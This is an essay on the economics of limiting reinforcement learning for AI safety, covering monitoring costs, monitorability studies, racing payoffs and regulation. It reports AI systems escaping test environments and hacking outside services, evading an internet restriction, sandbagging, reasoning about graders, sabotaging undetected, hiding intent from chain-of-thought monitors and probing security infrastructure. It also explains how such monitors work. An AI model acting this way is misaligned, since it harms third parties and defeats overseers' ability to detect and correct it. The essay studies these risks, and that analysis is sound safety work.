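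Anthropic also depends heavily on a few buyers. Muppidi and Hirsch report in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic's business* that five customers supplied about 25% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and that many customers can reduce or cancel their spending at any time. Together, the five spent about $8.3 billion, an average of $1.7 billion each. A buyer of that size would save $170 million by cutting its bill 10%, enough to pay a large team of engineers to move work elsewhere.

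A company can move only part of its work to a cheaper model by using software called a router, which sends easy tasks to that model and hard ones to a more expensive model. Suppose the company has 1,000 tasks a day, the strongest model costs $1 a task, and a smaller one can handle 70% of the tasks for 10 cents each. Routing lowers the daily bill from $1,000 to $370.

This would hurt a low-RL developer, because a router that picks the cheapest adequate model would never choose one that did the same work at k times the price. The developer could win some tasks where k is close to 1, such as coding tasks with good tests, but it would lose the others. A company that valued the low-RL model's safety would have to build that preference into the router or bypass the router.

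### Customers who pay for the strongest model

Many buyers nevertheless pay a great deal for the best results. Financial Express reports that Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900%, meaning existing customers spent roughly nine times as much as a year earlier. More than 11,900 customers had spent at least $100,000 over the previous twelve months, up from more than 950 a year before, and around 250 had spent at least $10 million. PitchBook attributes Anthropic's success to value rather than price.

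Customers also accept much higher token use when they get more for it. R&D World cites the research firm Gartner's estimate that agentic models need 5 to 30 times as many tokens per task as standard chatbots. Buyers have moved to agents anyway, because an agent can finish a job that a chatbot can only advise on. Gartner also expects developers to keep much of the savings from cheaper inference, which would leave more room for a surcharge than if they had to pass on all the savings to compete.

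But these customers, like those who choose GPT-6 Astra Pro, are paying more for better results, not for the same results. To attract them, the low-RL developer would have to spend enough on inference to beat the best RL-trained model, whose developer can also spend more on inference.

Anthropic's third-quarter sales suggest that customers respond to model quality. Revenue grew 47% from the second quarter, after growing almost 150% the quarter before. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes the slowdown largely to Anthropic's models having weakened relative to competitors', though he also mentions claims that demand is seasonal and concerns about one model's retention of customer data. Chip shortages could also have limited growth.

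Even so, Anthropic added more than $5 billion in quarterly revenue during what thezvi considers a rough patch. A developer with a slightly worse or more expensive model doesn't lose its customers immediately. Some customers have built their software around the model, and others would find that the better supplier has no spare capacity. This gives a developer that does little RL more time than the objection implies, at least while demand for compute exceeds supply.

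## Would developers pay this cost for safety?

Developers already accept some costs for safety measures that do little to win customers. The clearest figures come from the summer of 2026, when OpenAI began monitoring its most capable models more closely and paused part of its RL. Those costs can be compared with the inference multiplier k.

### Monitoring and pauses in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped their test environment during a test of hacking skill. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and code, and of four other services. On 7 August, OpenAI found early evidence that a separate model, later released as GPT-6 Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing dangerous capabilities.

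OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the monitoring OpenAI now uses. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to more powerful AI systems, which examine the model's actions and reasoning. If these systems find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they alert staff, who are expected to pause the work unless they can rule out a real problem within 30 minutes. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the compute used for the inference it covers, though the figure varies a lot between workloads.

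For that work, monitoring costs as much as a k of 1.2. In August it covered RL runs and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol used tools, and all use of Astra with tools. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that, according to a spokesperson, the cost came from internal research and customers wouldn't pay it. But when OpenAI released Astra in September, it added similar monitoring to all customer use of the model with tools, which OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes as coming "with significant compute cost". Monitoring is therefore now part of the cost of serving customers. Developers can probably afford it, since a 20% increase in all serving costs would have taken about three cents of each dollar of Anthropic's revenue in early 2026.

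A low-RL developer might have to pay for monitoring too. With k = 5 and the same 20% overhead, each monitored query to the low-RL model would cost six times as much as an unmonitored query to the RL-trained model. A monitored query to the RL-trained model would cost only 1.2 times as much. Even if limiting RL made monitoring unnecessary, the low-RL design would be cheaper than the monitored RL-trained model only if k were below 1.2.

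OpenAI also paused RL for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned RL run on hold for longer. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), it restarted that run on 28 August but continued to hold back some smaller experiments. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests this may be the first public case of a leading laboratory slowing a model specifically because of its hacking ability.

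The restrictions left few chips idle. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports OpenAI's own figures for the week after it moved Astra into more secure environments. The number of chips allocated to Astra-class models fell 59.2%, while the number allocated to other models rose 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the fall. Those percentages imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the chips in the analysis and that total use fell only about 2%. OpenAI lost time on its best model but kept using its hardware. By contrast, the extra inference in a low-RL design takes up chips that could have done other work.

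The time lost can also be expressed as a multiplier, k. If the cost of a given capability falls 13-fold a year, a two-week delay leaves a developer as far behind as a k of about 1.1 would. On 20 July, OpenAI shut down the system its training runs used to execute code. If it paused its largest run for the whole 39 days from that date, the equivalent k is about 1.3. Both values are below nearly all the values of k in the experiments on small models.

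Anthropic also accepted some delay. It said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had stopped external tests of hacking ability and, for several weeks, paused its higher-risk RL environments, the simulated settings in which models attempt tasks. A month earlier, according to Anadolu Agency, it had disclosed that Claude models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI paused again in September after an agent in a training run got around a restriction on internet access.

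Most of these measures followed an incident, and developers meant the pauses to be temporary. They show that a developer will accept something like a 20% surcharge or a month's delay just after seeing its own models do harm, but not that it would accept a permanent doubling of inference costs to prevent a kind of harm nobody has seen yet.

### The monitorability tax

OpenAI has also studied a choice much closer to a low-RL design, in which a developer uses more inference to get a more monitorable, and so safer, system. Monitorability is how well an observer can predict or detect a model's behaviour from its reasoning and outputs. The observer is usually another AI model that reads the first model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering.

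Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, score monitorability by multiplying two shares. The first is the share of cases with some property, such as cheating, that a monitor catches, and the second is the share of cases without that property that it clears. A monitor that catches 80% of cheating and clears 90% of honest work scores 0.72, and one that flips a coin scores 0.25. A monitor that flags everything scores zero because it clears no honest work. The score also lets researchers compare models that misbehave at different rates.

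Across 13 kinds of test, longer reasoning generally made models easier to monitor. Monitoring the reasoning also worked much better than monitoring only actions and final answers. The researchers trained a family of models that differed by a factor of 100 in pretraining compute, used RL to train each one on the same mathematics, science and coding tasks, and ran them at many levels of reasoning effort. A small model reasoning for a long time could match a large model reasoning briefly, and it was easier to monitor. One likely reason is that a larger model can do more of its thinking inside the network, where the monitor can't read it.

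OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) calls the disadvantage of choosing the smaller model a monitorability tax. There are two ways to measure it. The small model needs more inference compute to match the large model at low effort. If the large model gets the same extra compute, the small one performs somewhat worse, a trade OpenAI describes as "slightly reduced capabilities for far more monitorability".

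Suppose the small model has a quarter as many parameters and writes eight times as many tokens. It uses about twice as much compute, so k = 2. Erdil's rule is that speed falls with the square root of model size, so the small model generates tokens twice as fast and the user waits four times as long. If the large model writes 1,000 tokens at 60 tokens a second, the wait grows from 17 seconds to 67. OpenAI's comparison doesn't include waiting time. It also uses only one training run per model, and one of the models was noticeably out of line with the others.

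A developer could use less compute by questioning the model after it has answered. OpenAI found that asking a follow-up question, such as whether the model had used a hint, and letting the monitor read the reasoning behind its reply improved monitorability, especially when the original reasoning was short. The developer would need extra compute only for the answers it wanted to examine more closely. If it questioned the model about one answer in twenty, and each follow-up took as much compute as the original answer, total inference compute would rise by 5%.

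No developer appears to have announced that it serves a smaller model at higher effort to improve monitorability. OpenAI does measure monitorability, however. It has released much of its test suite for other developers to use and has added results to the safety reports of several earlier models.

OpenAI's design choices for Astra are a better sign of how much efficiency it will give up for safety. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture alarms* (2026), the model uses a technique called recurrent depth, which makes it more efficient but means that part of its reasoning isn't in natural language. OpenAI researchers replied that the company had limited how far it used the technique. If so, OpenAI gave up some efficiency to keep the model's reasoning readable, while still accepting some loss of readability. The public record doesn't show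 how large either loss was.

The tax also differs from the cost of a low-RL design because every model in the experiment went through RL, so the results don't show what happens when a developer replaces RL with inference. They suggest that using inference to write out intermediate steps, as in a scaffold that passes a plan from one call to the next, could make a low-RL system easier to supervise. Best-of-n sampling might not help in the same way, because each sample may contain little reasoning.

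### What a developer would get for its money

How much a developer should pay to use less RL depends on how much safer that would make its system. The evidence on this is mixed and comes mostly from OpenAI's studies of its own models.

The best evidence for cutting RL comes from *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), by OpenAI researchers Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya. They studied the reasoning model o3 during RL meant to raise its capabilities, before any safety training. As the RL went on, o3 reasoned more about how it might be graded or watched, which they call metagaming. On alignment tests, the share of attempts in which o3 wrote that it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the change, because metagaming also increased where reasoning length stayed about the same. Later RL runs on newer models showed a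 similar rise.

In one test, the researchers told the model that scoring above a certain threshold would block its deployment, which gave it a reason to do badly on purpose. Over the course of RL, the model mentioned being tested more often. This increase didn't occur when the researchers told it instead that scoring below the threshold would block deployment. The model therefore seems to have learned to think about the test when doing so might matter.

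Safety training didn't reliably remove metagaming. Between the end of this RL and the released model, the rate of metagaming on an impossible coding task fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%. On the test that rewarded deliberate failure, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, and misaligned actions rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. On a test that tempted the model to falsify records, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% and misaligned actions from 95.2% to 0.7%. The model may have come to behave well for good reasons, or it may have stopped writing down its reasoning about graders.

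A model has to think about graders to deliberately behave well for them, as Carlsmith's schemer does, but thinking about them isn't necessarily scheming. The model might want the reward, be trying to work out what an ambiguous instruction means, or have a longer-term goal to protect. In *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, a follow-up discussion, one contributor rejected the reassuring view that o3 merely wanted reward within each task. The contributor thought the correct interpretation was "we can't tell what it is".

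The habit may also have done little harm. On a test in which the model could give false answers to a safety board, its misaligned actions rose and fell during RL with no significant net change. On many of the other alignment tests they rose or stayed high, but successful reward hacking (getting a high score without doing what the developers intended) remained very rare in training. A sceptical post, *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, cites that low rate and the researchers' own statement that metagaming isn't harmful in itself.

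Guan and colleagues found little sign that RL makes models harder to monitor. They tracked o3 and GPT-5.1 Codex Max, a coding model, through large RL runs. Monitorability rose in the early steps and then stayed roughly level, apart from a considerable dip in the middle of the coding model's run. It mostly rose and fell with the length of the reasoning. They studied only two runs, and they expect that RL could still reduce monitorability at a larger scale, particularly if developers reward short reasoning. But the early rise complicates the low-RL proposal, because a model trained with no RL might be harder to monitor than one trained with a little.

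In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over its own reasoning and was less likely to mention incriminating information in it. When OpenAI instructed it to evade monitors, it could deliberately underperform without being caught, and its sabotage sometimes went undetected. OpenAI still considers Astra better aligned than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that observing no failures in its tests doesn't establish that the model is reliable elsewhere.

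RL is probably not the only cause of Astra's decline, because the model also has a new architecture and different pretraining data. According to The Next Web, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gives three reasons why monitoring is getting harder: models now mix their reasoning with messages that OpenAI has to supervise, they are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing anything down. More capable low-RL models might well have the last two problems too.

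None of these studies measures scheming. A monitorability score measures how likely an observer would be to notice certain kinds of behaviour, not whether a model has a hidden goal. OpenAI researchers are trying a more direct method. They train a model on documents saying that graders reward one style of code while the model's user or developer prefers another, then see whose preference it follows. That could show whether a model follows graders' preferences over those of its user or developer, but a model could do so without any long-term plan.

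Developers could also choose cheaper remedies than using less RL. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* describes training o3 to read and reason about rules against scheming before acting. Covert actions in tests fell from 13% to 0.4%, though some of that fall may have come from the model getting better at recognising tests, and a few serious failures remained. *Monitorability Is Trainable (2026)* reports that extra training substantially restored monitorability in test models that had lost it. If either method holds up, a developer could pay for it once instead of paying for more inference on every query.

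How developers do RL may matter as much as how much RL they do. *CoT Monitoring*, an earlier OpenAI paper, found that penalising a model too strongly for bad thoughts during training teaches it to hide its intent while it continues to cheat. It calls the performance a developer gives up by not grading the reasoning the "monitorability tax". OpenAI later discovered that graders had accidentally read the reasoning during some of its RL. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis of the evidence that this hadn't damaged monitorability. Keeping graders away from the reasoning costs far less than giving up RL, so a developer worried about monitorability would probably start there.

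### Safety that customers want

Developers readily adopt a safety technique that also improves the product, as *The case for a negative alignment tax* argues of RLHF. They may be starting to adopt monitoring for the same reason. A company that gives an agent access to its files and accounts has its own reasons to watch for deleted data or unauthorised payments, and Astra's monitor can stop such actions. But it can also interrupt legitimate work, including tasks that run for a long time.

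A low-RL agent could win customers in this way if it caused fewer costly accidents. Suppose inference for a task costs c with the RL-trained agent, an accident costs the customer L, and the low-RL agent lowers the chance of an accident by d. Leaving aside differences in speed, the low-RL agent is worth its extra cost when

(k − 1)c < dL

If a task costs $1 and the RL-trained agent causes a $5,000 loss once in 10,000 tasks, accidents cost 50 cents a task on average. A low-RL agent that halved the risk would save 25 cents a task, enough to justify a k of 1.25. If an accident would cost $100,000 instead, halving the risk would justify a k of 6.

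Nobody has shown that a low-RL agent would halve the risk, and the latest evidence suggests that good RL can lower it too. OpenAI set traps in its hardest hacking tasks by leaving security infrastructure within the model's reach. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to access it in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI attributes Astra's better behaviour to several changes, including more careful grading during RL.

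This argument is weaker for scheming, because a schemer that is waiting for an opportunity causes no accidents for the customer to notice. Much of the harm might also fall on people who never bought the product, so customers would pay too little for protection against scheming even if they understood the risk.

### Racing and cooperation

Developers may all be less cautious than they should be when everyone benefits from caution but only the cautious developer pays for it. Suppose two developers, A and B, compete for the same customers, and each decides whether to limit its RL. The table shows their hypothetical annual profits in billions of dollars, with A's profit first.

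| | B does unrestricted RL | B limits RL |
|---|---|---|
| A does unrestricted RL | 10, 10 | 16, 2 |
| A limits RL | 2, 16 | 8 + b, 8 + b |

If only one developer limits RL, it loses most of its customers to the other. If both do, each pays more for inference but keeps its market share. Here b is the amount each would pay for a safer industry. It appears only where both limit RL, on the assumption that one dangerous model is enough to cause a disaster.

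If b is less than 2, neither developer wants limits on RL, even if they apply to both. Between 2 and 8, both would be better off with limits on both, but each would do better still by breaking them while the other kept to them. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so promises alone achieve nothing. Above 8, each developer prefers to limit RL as long as the other does, but it has to trust that the other will. With b = 10, A should limit its RL only if it is more than 80% sure that B will.

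A smaller inference multiplier greatly reduces how confident A needs to be. Suppose that if only one developer limits RL, it gets 8.5 and its rival gets 11, and that if both do, each gets 9.5 plus b. With b still at 10, A needs to be only 15% sure that B will limit RL too. A low k therefore lowers the developer's own costs and also reduces the risk of limiting RL first.

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) lists five conditions that make AI companies more likely to cooperate: they trust each other, they gain more from joint caution, they lose less by being cautious alone, they gain less by exploiting a cautious rival, and they would be worse off in a race where neither side is cautious. Each condition corresponds to something in the table.

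*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models a race in which each team chooses how careful to be, care slows it down, and the winner's level of care determines the chance of disaster. More teams and more hostility between them can increase the danger. Surprisingly, more information about the teams' capabilities can also increase it, because a team that knows the race is close also knows that slightly less care could win it. This complicates Pachocki's proposal that regulators should make laboratories publish their progress towards AI that improves itself. Telling laboratories how far ahead their rivals are may speed up the race, even though information about whether rivals are keeping their safety commitments builds trust.

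Anthropic's behaviour in February 2026 fits the table well. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over a competitor. A company with a large lead loses little by slowing down alone, but in a close race it risks the outcome with a payoff of 2. Anthropic has reason to worry about that outcome because, according to its prospectus, many of its customers can reduce or cancel their spending at any time.

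OpenAI's pause in August fits the simple model less well. The model predicts that neither company would move first, but OpenAI slowed down when its closest rival hadn't agreed to, and only days after Anthropic had argued that its own safeguards were strong enough for it to carry on, as The Next Web reports. However, the pause was short, OpenAI's chips stayed busy, and customers could keep using its existing models, so OpenAI lost much less by moving first than is assumed in the table. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an AI safety group, thought the effort looked genuine but said its duration would depend on market pressure and on how hard alignment is to verify.

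Both companies have also asked for help in slowing down together. Before OpenAI announced its pause, they had signed a joint letter, "Pacing the Frontier", urging governments to help build tools that could slow automated AI development. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), Anthropic had already called for a global pause in June. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), Pachocki wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that he hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until there are shared safety standards, which he wants auditors, governments or international bodies to enforce. *An Alien Mind Jakub Pachocki Warns Us*, a commentary on the essay, interprets him as saying that OpenAI will hold back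 further scaling on its own if it must, but can't solve the problem alone.

In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to match him, according to the news agency ANI. Companies in the prisoner's dilemma wouldn't expect such pledges to hold. The exchange is therefore some evidence that the leading developers see the problem as one of trust, although hosting evaluators costs far less than doubling inference.

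Developers would find it hard to trust each other to keep to a limit on RL. From outside, an RL run looks much like ordinary use of the same chips, since both mostly generate text. An agreement would also have to cover repeated training on filtered answers, which has much the same effect as RL. Evaluators with access to training records could check for both, but only if the developers had first agreed on what counts as RL.

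### When someone might pay

A developer is most likely to accept a low-RL design for tasks where k is small. At k = 1.2, the surcharge is no larger than the one OpenAI already pays for monitoring. In the earlier examples, k was close to 1.2 only when the system could cheaply check every step, as in some programming tasks. A developer could start with those tasks and keep using an RL-trained model for the rest.

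A developer might accept a higher k for internal use, where a schemer could do the most damage and no customer compares prices. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's median researcher was using more than $600 of inference a day at the prices customers pay. If 100 alignment researchers each used that much for 250 days a year, k = 2 would add $15 million a year, which is small compared with OpenAI's reported costs of $34 billion in 2025. OpenAI already treats safety and alignment projects differently, having moved them into its more secure environments first. Doubling inference spending across the whole company would be much harder to accept, because a tenth of OpenAI's researchers each used more than $7,000 a day and their agents were speeding up work on the next model.

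Rules that bind every developer would remove much of the competitive penalty. In the payoff table, a fine of more than $8 billion a year for unrestricted RL would make limiting it the better choice whatever the other developer did. Liability could have a similar effect. If the law made developers pay for harm to outsiders, L in the accident formula would include that harm, and a higher k would be worth paying. But courts can make a company pay only if it survives the damage and someone can trace the damage to its model, so liability would do more to prevent ordinary accidents than disasters. A national rule would also leave foreign competitors free to undercut the companies it covered.

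A visible incident can, within weeks, change how much a developer will spend on safety, as the breach at Hugging Face did. OpenAI spent the money on isolating its training systems, monitoring its models and grading their behaviour more carefully, and then restarted its largest RL run. It did not commit to doing less RL. The case for a low-RL design would be stronger if investigators traced an incident to goals a model had acquired through RL. Without such a finding, developers would probably buy more monitoring, which at 20% costs less than almost any substitute for RL that researchers have measured.
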